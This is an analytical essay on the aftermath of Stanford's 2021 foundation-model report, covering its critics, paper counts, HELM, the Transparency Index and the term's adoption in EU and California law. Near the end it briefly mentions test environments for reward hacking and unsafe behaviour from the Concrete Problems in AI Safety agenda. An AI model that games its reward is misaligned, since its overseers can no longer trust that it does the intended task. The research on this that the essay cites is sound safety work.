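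Bommasani and Liang reply that attention to foundation models need not displace other work. They say that members of the centre also pursued unrelated research, and that some even pursued research that contradicted the approach. This shows that a large centre can contain variety, but the field may still have become less varied, since grants, students and computing time are limited.

Liang's career suggests that Bender and Malik had a point. He had worked on semantic parsing, which translates sentences into formal logic, and he told the podcast that part of him was "a little bit sad" about what foundation models lacked by comparison. Yet he was giving them all his attention, because progress was fastest there and the need most urgent. But it was GPT-3 that had changed his mind, not a name or a report. Companies would probably have drawn researchers to these models anyway, and the centre at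 most added to their influence. The models' success since then makes the question harder to settle, because nobody knows what the neglected approaches would have produced with the same money.

### Inviting the critics in

The organisers invited several likely opponents to speak at the workshop. Gebru, Bender and others from AI ethics declined. Margaret Mitchell had led Google's ethics team with Gebru, and Google had fired her too. She first wanted to refuse, but accepted because she respected many of the researchers there. She told the audience that Stanford HAI had started with too narrow a range of people, and questioned the drawbacks of relying on technology companies for computing power.

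Stanford CRFM put Malik on the panel about technology and scheduled Mitchell's keynote in the session on harms, the last of four. Its programme also listed ten topics for discussion, such as who might benefit from the models, who should be accountable when they cause harm and how to spread their benefits more widely. The topics did not include whether anyone should build the models. Bender asked on Twitter whether "Don't" was a possible answer, and whether industry would listen if universities or governments gave it. The report defends refusing to build a model, so the group had considered the first question. It could offer little on the second, since it expected companies to make the decisions.

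Afterwards the centre published critical commentaries on its own website, including those by Malik and by Marcus and Davis. This was valuable because the critics could explain their reasons at greater length than Twitter allowed, and anyone who found the report could also find the objections. The criticism also led Bommasani and Liang to explain the name more fully.

The seven people whom Bommasani and Liang thank for commentaries do not include Bender, Gebru, Mitchell or Whittaker. The exchange was therefore fuller with critics who doubted what the models could do than with those who doubted that Stanford should work so closely with industry. Whittaker warned on Twitter that wider access to computing resources could give even more power to the few companies that control them. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, compared industry control of research to doctors'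 endorsements of cigarettes in the 1950s. The centre was receiving money from Google and Microsoft by July 2022, according to a notice in the revised report. Bommasani and colleagues say the funding had no direct connection to the report, but the critics' question about independence remained open.

Critics who declined the workshop invitation may also have had little reason to attend. The organisers had already chosen the name, written the report and set the agenda, so attendees could only comment on these decisions, not help make them. The centre could have consulted these critics during the tournament, when a different name was still possible.

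### A looser term

Bommasani and Liang meant "foundation model" to be used alongside older terms that had different emphases, such as "large language model" for scale and "pretrained model" for later adaptation. Many people ignored these distinctions. By 2024, according to Liang's interviewer at Snorkel AI, people were using "foundation model", "large language model" and "generative AI" as synonyms, and sometimes just saying "ChatGPT".

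Scientists now apply the term to models that may not deserve it. In *Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) object that researchers who simulate physical systems often call a model a foundation model without showing that it works beyond a narrow set of problems. One such model transfers between equations, but only after fine-tuning that takes a lot of computation. Others do well on particular shapes or kinds of physics but haven't been shown to work elsewhere. Choi and colleagues worry that the label makes models hard to compare and will soon mean very little.

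The original definition makes this easy because it sets no threshold for breadth. Choi and colleagues propose a stricter definition for their field. Developers must train the model on a broad range of physical systems or scientific applications, and it must then work across different problems, shapes, tasks and physical conditions. It may need a little fine-tuning, but not retraining from scratch or changes to its structure.

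Choi and colleagues use the finite element method as their standard of comparison. Engineers have long used it to simulate things such as bridges and fluids by dividing them into small pieces. The same software can handle a new problem once the user changes the inputs, and mathematicians can prove how the method's errors behave. Choi and colleagues call such methods "foundational", a word Bommasani and Liang had avoided. They list mathematical guarantees as desirable but don't require them, because such guarantees are hard to establish for complex learned models.

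Choi and colleagues are not neutral judges, since they also present a framework they designed to meet the definition. The definition has no numerical threshold, so reviewers would have to decide how much breadth is enough, but authors can see from it what to demonstrate before using the name. It is also hard to meet, partly because scientific data are so bulky. A language model represents a word or part of a word with about a thousand numbers, while a single simulation can contain millions or even trillions, so developers of scientific models can train on far fewer examples. Choi and colleagues leave open whether any existing model qualifies.

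## Whether a research field followed

Five years after the launch, foundation models are one of the largest subjects in AI research, and lawmakers in several places have written rules for them. Most of this would probably have happened without the Stanford report. Its influence is easier to trace in the work of its own centre and in the wording of laws than in the growth of the research.

### Counting the papers

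*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that foundation model papers made up 2.07% of accepted papers at eight leading AI conferences in 2022, 10.29% in 2023 and 34.64% in 2024. The study found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for phrases including "foundation model", "large language model" and "language model". Researchers had been writing about language models for decades, so this count would have risen sharply even if nobody had adopted Stanford's term.

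The percentages are also imprecise. The study reports a share of zero for the ICLR conference in 2022, but that year ICLR published a paper with "Large Language Models" in its title, which introduced the popular fine-tuning method LoRA. The study gives the overall share for the three years as both 16.9% and 19.07%. The higher figure is correct only if the numerator includes 751 papers that were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn. If the yearly figures also include them, the 2024 figure is too high. COLM, a new conference on language modelling, also entered the count that year. The growth is still real. Between 2022 and 2024, the share rose from 0.4% to 15.7% at NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference, and from 5.8% to 59.5% at ACL, the main conference on language.

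OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, in the middle of this period. Submissions to ACL's 2023 conference were due around then, so few can have been about ChatGPT, and 12.7% of the accepted papers matched the search. EMNLP, another language conference, had its deadline the following June, and 29.4% of its accepted papers matched. The Stanford report had been public for more than a year before either deadline, so it can't explain the difference.

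ACL's share had already doubled before ChatGPT could have had much effect. The report may have contributed to that rise, but GPT-3 and the models that followed it also did. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that scientists' use of foundation models had been growing nearly exponentially since 2016, long before the report named them.

A better test of the report's influence would compare how often papers use "foundation model" and "large language model", especially in fields such as vision and biology, where the second term doesn't fit. Hao and colleagues publish only the combined count. Citations are a poor substitute because researchers have often cited the report only in passing, though they have cited it thousands of times. Hao and colleagues cite it beside ChatGPT and GPT-3 as if it were another successful model, although Stanford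 released no model with it. Trišović and colleagues found that citations of the models also overstated actual use, by 160% over five years.

Trišović and colleagues' wording is more informative. They mention the definitions from Stanford, the EU and the US Department of Homeland Security, then write their own, which stresses the money, data and expertise that the original training takes. Their catalogue includes AlexNet and other image models from before 2016, which belong to the older tradition of pretraining on labelled photographs. So researchers have applied the name even to models that predate it, and they haven't always used Stanford's definition.

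### Whether universities gained access

The Stanford group had argued that academics needed access to these models and the computing power to train their own. Academia has published more papers than industry. Hao and colleagues attribute 4,851 papers to 611 academic institutions and 1,425 to 163 companies, based on the senior author's employer. Among individual institutions, Google and Microsoft published the most, followed by Tsinghua University, Meta and Stanford. These figures exclude research that companies did not publish.

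Most of this research starts from a model that somebody else has trained. Only 13.3% of the papers focus on pretraining, while nearly half study how finished models behave or perform in use. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, the chips that run most AI training, whereas companies train their largest models on tens of thousands. Only about one paper in six reports its GPU count, and when the team surveyed authors, 46% of those whose papers gave a number said they had used more GPUs than they reported. Even several times as many would still be far fewer than companies use for their largest models.

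Academics most often worked with Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download. The report had called for this kind of access and proposed public computing to provide it, but the access came from a commercial decision by Meta.

Trišović and colleagues studied the use of foundation models across all of science. They collected 1,629 models and more than half a million papers that cite them, then used a language model to sort the citations into passing mentions, use and customization. By 2024, about 1.5% of all scientific publications used or customized a foundation model. The share was 38% in linguistics and 19% in computer science. Of the models scientists adopted since 2019, 78% were open.

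The models scientists adopt have not kept up in size with new ones. In 2015 the average model they adopted was 5.4 times larger than the average new model. By 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average one they adopted, and in every field they typically used models at least three years old. Trišović and colleagues suggest cost and technical difficulty as plausible reasons. A small model is also sometimes the right tool, for example for counting cells in photographs. They also found that papers using larger models appeared in more prestigious journals and gathered more citations, though richer laboratories may be better able both to use large models and to publish prominent work.

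The report predicted that the gap between private and open models would persist and perhaps grow, and on this evidence it was right. Public computing has been slow to arrive. SB 53, a California law from September 2025, provides for a consortium to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, but the plan is not due until January 2027 and depends on funding from the legislature.

### What the centre built

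CRFM's own projects are the easiest results to attribute to the launch. The center lists models for law, music, robotics and biomedicine among them, but it is best known for evaluating other people's models and the companies that make them.

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which the centre released in November 2022, grew out of the report's observation that nobody can test a general model on every use. A 50-person team ran 30 models on the same set of tasks and scored them for bias, toxicity and efficiency as well as accuracy. According to the HELM paper, developers had previously tested the average model on only 17.9% of the core tasks, so buyers and researchers often couldn't compare two models. The team raised that average to 96%. In *Improving Transparency in AI Language Models*, Bommasani, Zhang and colleagues presented the results to policymakers as a remedy for the lack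 of public information. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists later versions for images, audio and medicine.

HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, so volunteers fix what they can and nobody adds new results to the leaderboards. A leaderboard without the latest models soon loses most of its readers. The centre had the money and people to build a public testing service but not to run it indefinitely.

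The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies instead of models. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point, covering what goes into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. These three areas follow the report's chain from data to deployment fairly closely. Two researchers score each company independently and settle their disagreements before the company can contest the result.

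For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, a team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton collected public information on ten companies. The average score was 37, and Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* described even the highest scores, 47 to 54, as unimpressive. For the second edition, in May 2024, the team asked companies to submit reports instead, and 14 did. The average rose to 58. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, so the Index evidently prompted some of these disclosures.

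In December 2025 the average fell to 41. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the earlier progress had "deteriorated", but the two scores measure different things because the team had replaced 55 of the indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and deliberately made several stricter. The team also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the average would have been about 49. For six companies that hadn't submitted reports, including Anthropic and Mistral, the team went back to collecting public information, which tends to give lower scores.

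The drop in participation is better evidence of a decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of contacted companies agreed to submit reports in 2024, and 30% in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs disclosed its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still scored in the top three overall.

 

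IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last. The most influential companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, scored in the middle. On average, companies earned 9.2 of the 34 points for data, computing and other inputs. Outsiders still mostly can't see how developers choose their data, a problem the Stanford group complained about in 2021.

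The Index also bears on whether a university can criticise companies that fund it. It publishes poor scores for some of the industry's richest companies, including Google, as Liang had promised the centre could. But the ties remain close. Kevin Klyman, one of the 2025 edition's leading authors, took a job at Google that October. Wan and colleagues disclose this, and say that the scores were already final and that Bommasani reviewed Klyman's contributions.

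The centre could have built both projects without first writing a 200-page report. Others were also working on evaluation. A Google-led collaboration of more than 400 authors released BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, five months before HELM. It is harder to think of who else would have done the transparency work in 2023.

### The term's path into law

Lawmakers began using "foundation model" in 2023. The definitions are close enough to compare phrase by phrase.

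| Text | Term | Main elements of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford report, 2021 | Foundation model | Trained on broad data at scale; adaptable to a wide range of downstream tasks |
| European Parliament's position, June 2023 | Foundation model | Trained on broad data at scale; designed for generality of output; adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | Displays significant generality; competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks; can form part of many downstream systems |
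| California SB 53, 2025 | Foundation model | Trained on a broad data set; designed for generality of output; adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks |

Stanford coined the term "foundation model", so a legislature that uses it is borrowing from the report, directly or indirectly. The European Parliament's definition also repeats the report's phrase "broad data at scale". The wording was very likely copied, but the legal text doesn't credit a source, so the link is an inference.

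The final AI Act dropped the name "foundation model" for a version of "general purpose AI systems", the term that the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, had used in its position of December 2022. Some of Stanford's language survived. The Act describes such models as ones that may be trained "using self-supervision at scale", a phrase also found in the longer definition on the report's web page. But the EU probably didn't need Stanford's name to decide to regulate these models, since it ended up regulating them under another.

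California's wording is closer to the Parliament's than to Stanford's. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) includes "generality of output" and "distinctive tasks", which appear in the Parliament's definition but not in Stanford's. The drafters probably took these phrases from the Parliament's definition or from a text based on it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), gives the bill's definition without citing a source.

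The law also adds a threshold, which Stanford's definition lacked. Its duties apply to developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the heaviest duties apply to those developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Computing power and revenue therefore determine who must comply much more than the term "foundation model" does.

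Several people who worked on the Stanford report later advised California on AI policy. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics and policy experts for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, who had co-written the Stanford report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's advice. Bommasani was one of its two lead writers, and Liang and Daniel Ho, another 2021 co-author, were senior advisers. The writing group also included Deb Raji, who had once proposed calling the models "large base models".

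Few academics have affected a statute as directly as the California report's working group affected SB 53. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The law's findings name the working group, and one finding copies word for word the report's principle about building "a robust and transparent evidence environment".

But this effect came from the 2025 report, which had a narrower subject. The working group left out labour, the environmental impact of data centres and many kinds of misuse, which the Stanford report had covered. The law concentrates on catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In 2021 the Stanford group had called catastrophic risks speculative and given them only a few pages. The launch helped its leading authors become people a governor would consult, but their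 advice four years later only partly followed the original agenda.

The Transparency Index may also have had some influence in Europe. Wan and colleagues write that the 2023 edition contributed to the AI Act's transparency requirements and to a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. They are describing their own project's effect, and similar proposals for documenting models predate the Index.

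### Beside two other agendas

Explicit praise of the Stanford report for setting a research agenda is hard to find. Rohin Shah recommended it as a guide to applications, and Potts praised the community it created, but he was one of its authors. Critics came closer to crediting it with influence on other research, since Bender feared that claims like the report's would draw attention away from other work.

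Two earlier papers also tried to set an agenda, on a smaller scale. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described ways in which a learning system might cause accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because it wasn't told not to. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) discussed how AI systems could help people and machines work together for mutual benefit.

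| | *Concrete Problems* | *Cooperative AI* | Stanford report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Six, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley | Eight, mostly at DeepMind | More than 100, at Stanford |
| Breadth | Five technical problems | Four abilities needed for cooperation | 26 sections, from robotics to law |
| New institution | None | Cooperative AI Foundation, 2021 | CRFM, 2021 |
| What followed | Test environments and work on human feedback | Grants, workshops and contests | HELM, the Transparency Index and a term in law |

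*Concrete Problems* proposed experiments for each of its five problems, and researchers soon ran some of them. In 2017 DeepMind released simple grid worlds for testing whether a program showed unsafe behaviour such as reward hacking. The same year Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had both co-written the paper, helped show that a system could learn a task from people's judgements of which of two attempts was better. Companies later used this method to train chatbots. Christiano had been writing about similar ideas before 2016, so the paper doesn't deserve all the credit, but readers can trace particular problems in it to later experiments. It is harder to do this for the Stanford report, because its questions are far more numerous and often broader.

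The cooperation agenda has had a smaller effect, but it is easier to tell how much of that effect is due to the agenda itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation began with a $15 million donation and has funded research that would have been hard to fund elsewhere, since no company was about to make the subject famous. ChatGPT, by contrast, made foundation models famous and drew in far more researchers than the Stanford report could have.
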